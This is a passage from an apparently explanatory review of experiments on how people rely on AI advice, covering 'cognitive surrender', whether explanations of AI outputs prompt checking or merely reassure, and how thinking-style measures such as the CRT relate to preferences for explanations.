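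This time participants rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2 with the assistant available and 77.5 without it, and was no lower when the assistant was wrong. Still, an extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

### Who followed the wrong advice?

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires on their trust in AI and how much they like effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

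| | Higher trust in AI | Higher need for cognition | Higher fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant (Study 1) | More | Less | Less, but not significantly |
| Followed wrong advice once consulted (Study 1) | More | No reliable difference | Less |
| Consulted the assistant (Study 2) | More | Less, but not significantly | No reliable difference |
| Followed its advice once consulted (Study 2) | More | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
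| Followed wrong advice instead of rejecting it and answering correctly (all studies) | More | Less | Less |

Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. (A standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than five people in six.) But participants rated their trust after the test, and those in the first two studies got no feedback, so people who had relied on the assistant and thought it had done well might have reported more trust for that reason.

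The paper's abstract links low need for cognition to greater surrender, but the results are more mixed. In Study 1, people who enjoy thinking consulted the assistant less and were more accurate when it was wrong. When they did consult it, they followed its advice about as often as anyone else, so they seem to have avoided its errors mainly by not asking. In the pooled data, they were also more likely to reject wrong advice and answer correctly, and each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with roughly half the odds of surrender. The pooled result rests on more data, so the trait probably does help a little after consultation, although neither Study 1 nor Study 2 could detect this on its own.

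One comparison in Study 2 makes the link between need for cognition and consulting the AI look more certain than it is. Shaw and Nave report an extremely small p-value for the difference in need for cognition between AI-Users and Independents. But the test statistics imply thousands of observations from 485 people, so the test seems to have counted each person several times. Their regression on the same question gave a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold for significance.

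Study 1 also measured need for closure, the preference for a definite answer over uncertainty. People who scored high on it consulted the assistant no more often than others, but followed its answers more often when they did. The result barely reached statistical significance, and the later studies did not include the questionnaire.

### A third system

Shaw and Nave based the experiments on what they call Tri-System Theory, which adds System 3, reasoning that an AI carries out outside the person's brain, to System 1 (intuition) and System 2 (deliberation). They argue that older theories assume all thinking happens in the head, and so don't explain how someone decides, from moment to moment, whether to hand a problem over. System 3 does analytical work like System 2 but, like System 1, takes almost no effort from the user.

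The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Intuition | The person gives the first answer that comes to mind. |
| Deliberation | The person senses a conflict or feels unsure, and works the answer out. |
| Cognitive offloading | The person keeps reasoning and uses the AI for part of the work. |
| Cognitive surrender | After a brief intuitive reaction, the person adopts the AI's answer without checking it. |
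| Autopilot | The AI's answer becomes the person's response with no thinking in between. |
| Hybrid routes | The person checks the AI's answer before adopting it, overrides it, or finds reasons for it afterwards. |

The theory depends most on the contrast between offloading and surrender. In cognitive offloading, people hand a limited task to something outside the head, such as a calculator. This is the older idea, and the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed it in 2016. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that someone using a calculator stays in charge of the reasoning. In surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". An accountant who adds up expenses in a spreadsheet is offloading, while one who asks a chatbot whether an expense is tax-deductible and files whatever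 it says may be surrendering.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the same contrast to schoolwork. It argues that students still had to do the reasoning when they used calculators and search engines, whereas generative AI lets them hand it over, and that this is why AI reduced how much mathematics students retained. The explanation is plausible, but the paper infers how students thought from how much they learned.

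In a pooled analysis of the Wharton experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at questions on which people had consulted the AI assistant and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender and rejecting it for the right one as offloading. Surrender made up 73.2% of cases and offloading 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the question wrong. When people received pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

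These labels describe kinds of thinking, but the researchers assigned them by outcome. Someone who carefully checked the assistant's reasoning but missed the flaw would count as surrendering. Someone who solved the problem first, asked the assistant out of curiosity and ignored its reply would count as offloading, even though they had delegated nothing to it. The experiments also did not measure whether people recognized that they had let the AI decide, which is part of Nave's description.

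Whether the theory needs a third system is debatable. Type 1 and Type 2 processes both take place in a person, while an AI supplies an answer that the person then uses one of those processes to accept or examine. In these terms, surrender is a Type 1 acceptance of an outside answer, much like Chaiken's listener relying on the rule that experts are usually right. Offloading keeps Type 2 processing involved. Shaw and Nave's own table of routes includes a brief System 1 step in surrender.

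They would answer that an AI is more than another source of advice, because its presence changes how people use their own intuition and deliberation. Shaw adds that a human expert covers one field, isn't always available and tends to express doubt, while a chatbot answers confidently on almost anything at any hour. These are good reasons to expect people to defer to chatbots more often than to experts. But explaining that deference doesn't obviously require a new kind of thinking, and dual-process theory can describe everything the three experiments measured.

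In an earlier proposal, from 2024, Chiriatti and four colleagues suggested calling AI System 0 because it can shape thinking before either human system starts. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes System 0 as a preprocessor that filters what people see and which possibilities they consider, and gives recommendation systems as an example. A shopper may deliberate carefully over ten products without ever learning about the thousand others the software left out. The Wharton experiments don't test this, since participants saw the whole question before they decided whether to consult the AI. According to *AI as Part of Self*, System 0 still lacks direct empirical support.

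### Could the participants simply have trusted it?

People had good reason to expect right answers from a chatbot on these puzzles. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) includes results from Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) on 150 new CRT-type questions. People got 38% of them right and ChatGPT-4 got 96%. Someone who knew this could decide, after some thought, to follow the chatbot every time. In the Wharton experiments, that person would have confidently adopted every wrong answer, and each would have counted as surrender.

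However, these answers were easy to check. Testing the 10-cent answer takes a few seconds. People who skip such a quick check have scrutinized the answer very little, whatever their reason, so "minimal scrutiny" may fairly describe what most participants did. But it doesn't follow that they gave up control of their thinking, which is a stronger claim.

Shaw and Nave anticipate part of this objection. They say Study 3 helps distinguish surrender from a simple rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right", because feedback exposes the AI's errors and should weaken deference based on how accurate the AI seems. Deference did weaken, but a good deal remained.

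What remained could still be trust. Participants in Study 3 could consult the assistant on six questions, and it was wrong on about three. If someone had previously seen a chatbot solve 19 of 20 such puzzles, its record would still be 22 out of 26, or 85%, even after they consulted it on all six questions and noticed all three errors. That is far better than most people do alone. A more cautious person would give the recent errors extra weight, since this assistant might be worse than the ones they knew. But continuing to trust it after three mistakes isn't a sign that someone has stopped thinking.

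Study 3 also changed pay and feedback together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Two later sets of experiments, on different kinds of questions, varied them separately.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied pay without giving feedback. They asked 3,132 people about obscure film details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this at every question. Among people with access to the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 for those without. They also got more answers right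 (16% compared with 11%) and declined to answer more often (8% compared with 2%). The stakes made no difference to accuracy among people without access to the AI. Money can evidently make people rely less on an AI even without feedback, though the effects were modest.

The same researchers point out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell careless deference from sensible delegation. They argue that their design solves the problem, because nobody could be delegating sensibly to a tool that is nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that it was nearly always wrong. If *p* is the chance a participant gives the AI of being right, the expected gain in cents from copying its answer is

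10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. Anyone who thought the AI more likely right than wrong had a reason to copy it instead of answering "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once one was available, or missed a warning signal because the answer was fluent.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without paying for accuracy. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. Many of them then discussed five of their answers with an AI. It argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four, and some students learned the correct answer after each. On the fifth, the AI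 always argued against the answer that the student had been most confident about and had got right. These are the shares who switched to the AI's wrong answer:

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record had a large effect on students who received feedback but no reliable effect on those who didn't. The students with feedback sensibly relied on the AI when its record was good and mostly ignored it when its record was poor. The 67% who gave up a correct answer were wrong, but they had just seen the AI be right four times in a row. Other students received only a one-line hint from the AI, with no argument, and far fewer of them switched. Among those given feedback, more still switched when the AI's record was good (25%) than when it was poor (6%). Jones and colleagues suggest that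 students may simply have learned how reliable the AI's answers were.

The results of their second experiment are harder to explain as sensible trust. Students received no feedback, and the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. An AI that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 89% of students, about the same as one that had been right on all four (90%). Yet in a survey afterwards, students rated the unreliable AI as wrong more often than the reliable one. Some had apparently noticed signs of its errors without acting on them, though they may have worked this out only when they answered the survey. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to start low and grow, but it started high and fell only when students had evidence of mistakes.

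Both pay and feedback can change reliance, and each could have contributed to the result of Study 3. Feedback seems to have the stronger effect, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison. It may prompt people to think harder, and it also shows them how often the AI is wrong. An experiment could separate these effects by telling one group at the start that the assistant errs on half the questions and giving another group only a reason to be careful.

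Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational" and say that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. Shaw worries in the same call that people who get good results from AI in a field such as coding may carry the habit over to questions about mental health, where AI's accuracy may be very different. They could do this without thinking at all, or they could think carefully but generalize too far from a good record.

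## Do explanations make people check an AI or only reassure them?

The assistant in the Wharton experiments gave a short explanation with each answer, and most people who consulted it followed it even when it was wrong. Designers of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs, hope instead that explanations will help people catch mistakes. For example, if a program rejects a loan and its explanation shows that it counted the applicant's rent twice, a bank clerk should notice the error, which the rejection alone wouldn't reveal.

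Dual-process theory gives a reason to doubt that explanations make people check an AI's answers. Comparing an explanation with the facts of a case takes Type 2 processing for every new answer, but noticing that there is an explanation takes almost no effort. Users may therefore treat an explanation as a sign of competence and accept the answer without following the reasons, much as Chaiken's listeners relied on the rule that experts are usually right. In that case, explanations would increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

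### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known evidence that empty explanations can reassure people comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which someone asked to use a photocopier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people were more likely to agree if the request ended with "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations without any real information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real explanations did.

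Both results suggest that people can respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. But the researchers measured compliance and trust, and inferred that people weren't thinking. Someone at the photocopier could notice that the reason was empty and still let the other person go first to be polite.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's advice on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. In many earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that merely encouraged people to follow it blindly would have looked useful. One of Bansal's tasks was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and another was answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. This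 is evidence that people relied on the AI more, but they may have either skipped the reasons or read them and found them convincing.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this evidence differently. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the task alone. In earlier experiments, explanations often didn't do this. For example, participants checking an AI's answer about a passage had to read an explanation that took about as much effort as the passage itself. People who find both options tiring may well do neither and accept the answer.

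To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a route from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so checking the route would reveal the error. Participants received feedback during practice but not afterwards.

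The researchers varied the size of the maze (10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares), the form of the explanation and the reward. The explanation was either a highlighted line on the maze or written directions ("left, up, right"). In one study, participants earned 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze.

The paper gives the results as estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds. An estimate of 1.74, for example, means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion differ by a factor of *e*^1.74, or about 5.7. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows what each difference would mean for someone who otherwise accepted half of the wrong suggestions.

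| Comparison | Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of suggestion alone | 10 × 10 | No reliable difference | – |
| Highlighted route instead of suggestion alone | 25 × 25 | No reliable difference | – |
| Highlighted route instead of suggestion alone | 50 × 50 | Divided by 5.7 | 15% |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | Divided by 5.1 | 16% |
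| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | Divided by 5.1 | 16% |
| 50-cent reward instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | Divided by 2.5 | 28% |

In the study of rewards, the highlighted route again reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, this time cutting the odds of it by a factor of about 12. Written directions made no difference compared with the suggestion alone. This counts against the idea that explanations always reassure people, because the written directions should then have increased overreliance. However, the researchers deliberately left out anything that might build trust, such as a name for the AI, so a friendly chatbot might have a different effect.

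The evidence that explanations help only with hard tasks is weaker than the table suggests. In the smallest mazes, the estimate is so uncertain that the highlighted route could have divided the odds of overreliance by almost 9 or multiplied them by 5. The researchers also included a small maze only if all six testers had solved it, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce. The comparison between highlighted and written routes is more informative because the mazes and suggestions were of the same kind and only the effort of checking differed. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random.

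In a small exploratory study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes even easier to see. Fifteen people saw a route that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and their overreliance was 0%. This shows that people don't follow an AI they know is wrong, but the help is unrealistic because a program that can tell when its route crosses a wall could find another route.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer. The lower offer started at 50 credits, rose when they turned it down and fell when they accepted it, so it moved towards the point where they had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.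 They evidently noticed how much effort an explanation saved, as the theory requires.

None of this work measured thinking directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort, but people may notice a highlighted route that runs through a wall without much thought. If so, the highlighting was useful because it reduced overreliance, but it did so by making deliberation less necessary rather than by making people think harder.

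### What it costs to check one maze

To see the difference between the two kinds of explanation, suppose a person needs three minutes to solve a 50 × 50 maze alone because most of its corridors are dead ends. The AI suggests the exit on the left and gives a 120-step route.

A participant can check a highlighted route by following the line by eye and looking for a wall in the way, which takes perhaps 15 seconds. Checking a list of directions takes longer, because the participant has to read each word, find the next square and keep their place in the list. At a second and a half per step, this takes 180 seconds, as long as solving the maze. The check would end sooner if the route hit a wall, but the participant can't know beforehand whether it will.

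| Maze and explanation | Solving it alone | Checking the route | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50, highlighted line | 180 seconds | 15 seconds | 165 seconds |
| 50 × 50, written directions | 180 seconds | 180 seconds | None |
| 10 × 10, highlighted line | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |

The written directions contain the same information as the line but don't make the AI's answer easier to check. The line does, though the small maze takes hardly any effort to check without it. Whether even an easy check is worth making also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a mistake matters.

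Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to account for why explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that judging the tone of a text was too easy for an explanation to help, and that the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made after the results were known. Unless researchers separately measure how much effort it takes to do the task and to follow the explanation, they can attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

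Mazes also have the unusual advantage that anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. By contrast, many AI systems explain an output by listing the factors that influenced it. A loan applicant may understand that income raised a credit score and a recent move lowered it, and still be no closer to knowing whether the score is right.

### Can explanations make reliance worse?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied explanations of this second kind in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was wrong about half of the cars. For 102 of the participants, the screen also showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer.

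The researchers counted harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Participants made 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches on average, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both of these beliefs went with more harmful switches. Once the researchers took the two beliefs into account, transparency itself went with fewer harmful switches. Their model adds up these opposing effects as follows, with positive numbers meaning more harmful switches:

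transparency itself: −0.255
through belief in its competence: 0.796 × 0.265 ≈ 0.211
through its responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 ≈ 0.217
total: −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people spot an AI's mistakes but also make them trust it too much and feel less responsible for the result. They may be right, but their experiment is only weak evidence that the explanations themselves did harm. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent or competent. As with the trust ratings in the Wharton experiments, people may have rated the AI highly because they had followed it.

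The two groups differed little when compared directly. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars, a difference that chance could easily produce among 200 people. The correlation with helpful switches was 0.039. The explanations therefore did little to improve people's judgement, and there is at most a hint that they made it worse. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure System 1 or System 2 processing and used dual-process theory only to interpret the results. They suggest tracking eye or mouse movements to find out whether people inspect the explanations.

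*Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku (Roos, 2025), also varied how forcefully the AI gave its advice. Roos divided 163 people into five groups and had them make everyday decisions, such as choosing a product or a job candidate. One group had no AI. In the other four, the AI gave a recommendation with no explanation, a short explanation or a detailed explanation, or strongly recommended an option. On average, participants followed right advice or rejected wrong advice 75% of the time.

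The groups did not clearly differ. A test across all five gave a p-value of 0.098, which is below the lenient threshold of 0.10 that Roos adopted but above the usual 0.05. When Roos adjusted for participants' age, familiarity with AI and other traits, their group did not significantly predict appropriate reliance (p = 0.703). With about 32 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

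Roos's main conclusion is that cognitive biases explain how the type of advice affects reliance. The final model, which includes these biases, accounts for 84% of the variation in reliance between people. But Roos identified the biases from people's answers and didn't measure their thinking. Accepting wrong advice counted as "automation bias", and rejecting right advice and choosing a wrong answer counted as "algorithm aversion". Largely the same choices lowered a person's reliance score, so the close fit mostly comes from how the biases were defined.

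People who rated the AI's advice as more trustworthy relied on it less appropriately. Each extra point on the seven-point trust scale was associated with an appropriate-reliance score about 10 percentage points lower. This is consistent with trust leading to overreliance, although people's choices may have partly shaped their trust ratings.

### Long, confident and fluent

Language models have made explanations much more common. They can write a fluent one for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Many also show a "reasoning trace", the text a model generates before its answer, or a summary of it. Researchers warn that this text may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

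An explanation can reassure people just by being long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate this, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the result may well still hold because it is about how people respond to explanations.

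The wording of an explanation can also be informative. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers give some indication of whether it is right. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded explanations to sound unsure where the model's probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured confidence, so they can't say whether readers studied the longer explanations or were just impressed by their length. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that persuasive or story-like explanations substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

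In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring whether people check an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Most of the reasoning contained a deliberate flaw. Participants first said whether it contained an error, and then how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

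| Reasoning | Said there was an error |
|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People often missed gaps in the reasoning they were shown, perhaps because they filled in the missing step themselves or thought it too obvious to mention. Those who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much (3.12 on a seven-point scale) as people who were shown reasoning without a flaw (3.23). Those who noticed a flaw trusted it much less (1.99).

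Park and colleagues also varied the tone. When the wording was confident, with words such as "definitely", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages are too low to come from the flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include responses to the flawless reasoning too. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one, rather than making them read less carefully. Asking people to look for errors also prompts them to check, and chatbot users normally aren't asked to do so.

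### When users can't check the answer

Most of the participants in these experiments could at least try to judge the answer for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked at people who mostly couldn't. They gave high school graduates very hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, each with a different kind of explanation:

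| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though only slightly for wrong ones. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw traces judged about 60% of answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments on both sides, compared with 54% for people who saw no explanation.

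The researchers favour two-sided explanations because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. The idea is promising, since an argument against an answer presents a conflict that the reader might otherwise never notice. But each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so the drop in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. They may have relied on how easy the trace was to follow, much like the feeling of rightness that comes with a fluent answer. This cue was useful here because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. The experiment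 did not measure whether people worked through the steps.

Timing people might not show whether an explanation made them check an AI's answer or only reassured them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help, and the time they took was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.10). Among those who had a model's explanation, more time went with lower accuracy (−0.54), perhaps because people spent longest on the claims they found hardest. Records of real chatbot conversations are also limited because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but little of what users believe or later decide.

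Links to sources might help more than a model's own arguments because they give the user something outside the model to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the maze experiments if people open the source and can quickly find the relevant passage. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer, so users may take a link as a sign of competence too.

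Showing people the evidence for each claim may not make them rely on an AI less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in a model's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. The 26 people who tried it trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less. The paper suggests that some of them had too little time to edit the answers, and that an interface that displays its evidence may itself seem trustworthy.

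## Whose thinking style leads them to seek and examine explanations?

Experiments on explanations mostly compare group averages, which can hide the difference between people who work through an AI's reasons and people who notice that it gave some and move on. Dual-process theory suggests that these people might differ in thinking style, a fairly stable tendency to reason intuitively or deliberately. If people have such a style, deliberative people should want explanations more than others do and check them more carefully. Designers could then give each kind of person an explanation that suits them.

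This prediction conflates asking for an explanation, preferring one kind to another, and examining its content. Suppose a bank's software rejects Omar's loan application. He might click a button marked "Why?" to ask for an explanation, prefer a full list of reasons to the single most important one, and examine the list closely enough to notice that it gives the wrong income. Someone can do any of these without the others. A person who prefers full lists may never click the button, and a person who clicks it may only skim the explanation.

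### How psychologists measure thinking style

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a test with right and wrong answers. The other common measures are questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | Resisting a tempting first answer | The bat-and-ball problem |
| Need for cognition scale | Seeking out and enjoying effortful thinking | "I would prefer complex to simple problems" |
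| Rational-Experiential Inventory | Reliance on reasoning and trust in intuition, scored separately | "I have a logical mind"; "I believe in trusting my hunches" |
| Actively open-minded thinking scale | Willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view | "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (disagreement raises the score) |
| General Decision-Making Style scale | Rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous styles | Rational: "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way" |
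| Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire | Vigilance, hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination | Vigilance: "I consider how best to carry out the decision"; buck-passing: "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" |

These measures overlap but don't all capture the same thing. The psychologist Seymour Epstein and colleagues gave the Rational-Experiential Inventory separate scores for reasoning and intuition because people who rely heavily on reasoning may also trust their hunches, as many good chess players do. A low reasoning score doesn't make someone intuitive. Actively open-minded thinking is more about treating evidence fairly than about effort, since a person can enjoy thinking hard and do it only to defend an existing opinion. It may be the most relevant quality for judging an AI's reasons, but researchers who study explanations have mostly used the other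 scales.

The Melbourne questionnaire comes from Irving Janis and Leon Mann's research on how people cope with the stress of making decisions. Vigilant people gather information before they choose, hypervigilant people choose in an anxious rush, and buck-passers leave the choice to someone else. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Passing the Buck to AI* that these are ways of coping that can change with the situation, unlike stable personality traits. Buck-passing also differs from intuition, because a person can think hard about whom to leave a decision to.

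### Does the CRT measure reflection or arithmetic?

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to distrust the answer of 10 cents and then do the algebra. Someone who answers 10 cents has probably failed at the first step, while someone who answers 15 cents has resisted the tempting answer but made a mistake in the algebra. The usual scoring marks both answers wrong, so a low score may reflect poor arithmetic.

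In 2015 Aleksandr Sinayev and Ellen Peters scored reflection and numerical ability separately on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and reflection added nothing. Frederick's original data also suggest that mathematical ability matters a great deal. CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admission test, but at only 0.24 with scores on the verbal part.

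To reduce the CRT's reliance on arithmetic, Keela Thomson and Daniel Oppenheimer introduced a version in 2016 that needs hardly any. One question asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. Many people answer "first", but the correct answer is "second". The new questions also helped because people who take part in many online studies have often seen the CRT's bat-and-ball problem before. The original test probably measures a mixture of reflection, numerical ability and, online, familiarity with the questions.

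Questionnaires avoid the arithmetic but rely on people to know and report how they think. They also agree poorly with the test. Frederick found a correlation of only 0.22 between CRT scores and need for cognition. Suppose researchers used each measure to divide the same people into a more deliberative half and a less deliberative half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of people whom both measures put in the same half would be

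1/2 + arcsin(0.22) / π ≈ 57%

Tossing a coin would give 50%. So the "deliberative" people in one study may be quite unlike those in the next.

When researchers call a questionnaire reliable, they usually mean that its items agree with each other. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, measured need for cognition with only three items, including the one in the table, and reports a consistency of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. People who said they preferred complex problems also tended to agree with the other two items. That consistency doesn't show whether they would think harder about a chatbot's answer. The weak correlation with the CRT doesn't prove that either measure is bad, since one measures what people enjoy and the other measures how they do on three puzzles.

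### Who prefers more detail?

The idea that thinking style shapes what people want from an explanation draws heavily on consumer research. In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) studied how consumers respond to mechanistic detail about how a product works. An advertisement for a stain remover might say only that it lifts out stains, or add that enzymes cut the proteins in the stain into pieces small enough for water to carry away.

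People with high CRT scores tended to be "explanation fiends", who were dissatisfied with shallow explanations and wanted to know the mechanism. People with low scores tended to be "explanation foes", who felt they understood less after a detailed explanation than after a rough one, and liked products less when the details were included.

Fernbach and colleagues connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, the unjustified belief that one understands how something works. People who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were more prone to it. When explanation foes tried to explain a product themselves, they found that they couldn't, and were then willing to pay less for it. Explanation fiends were willing to pay more after the same exercise. The researchers suggest that foes dislike detail because it destroys their sense of understanding.

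Another possible explanation is that foes found the details hard to follow, in which case a clearer account of the same mechanism might appeal to them. This is plausible if the CRT partly measures ability. The illusion better explains the result about willingness to pay, because those consumers had no difficult text to read, but both explanations could be true.

The consumer goods company Unilever supported the study, and Steven Sloman, one of the researchers, recommends in a University of Colorado Boulder press release (2012) that marketers give the two groups different explanations. But a shopper who dislikes an explanation can buy something else, while someone refused a loan by a program needs to know whether the refusal was right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for designers of explainable AI, cites the study as part of what it calls a small body of research on how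 people differ in their response to explanations.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, applied the CRT to explanations of automated decisions. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They showed people pairs of explanations and asked which one a fictional customer would prefer. The explanations differed in three ways:

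- They gave three reasons or six.
- The reasons were specific, such as a visit to basketballnews.com, or general, such as visits to sports websites.
- They listed the factors behind the decision or were counterfactual, meaning that they described what would have changed it.

In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of targeted advertisements and loan refusals. In the second, 960 people judged explanations of loan decisions only. The loans were for a laptop or a house, and were either granted or refused.

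The researchers expected deliberative people to prefer both more reasons and more specific ones. CRT scores had no reliable connection with the number of reasons people preferred. In every loan case, however, people with higher scores had a stronger preference for specific reasons. The connection was strongest for refused mortgages. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a person's CRT score exceeds the average, and let *b* be the appeal that specific reasons add to an explanation. The paper's estimates then give

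*b* = 0.661 + 0.383*z*

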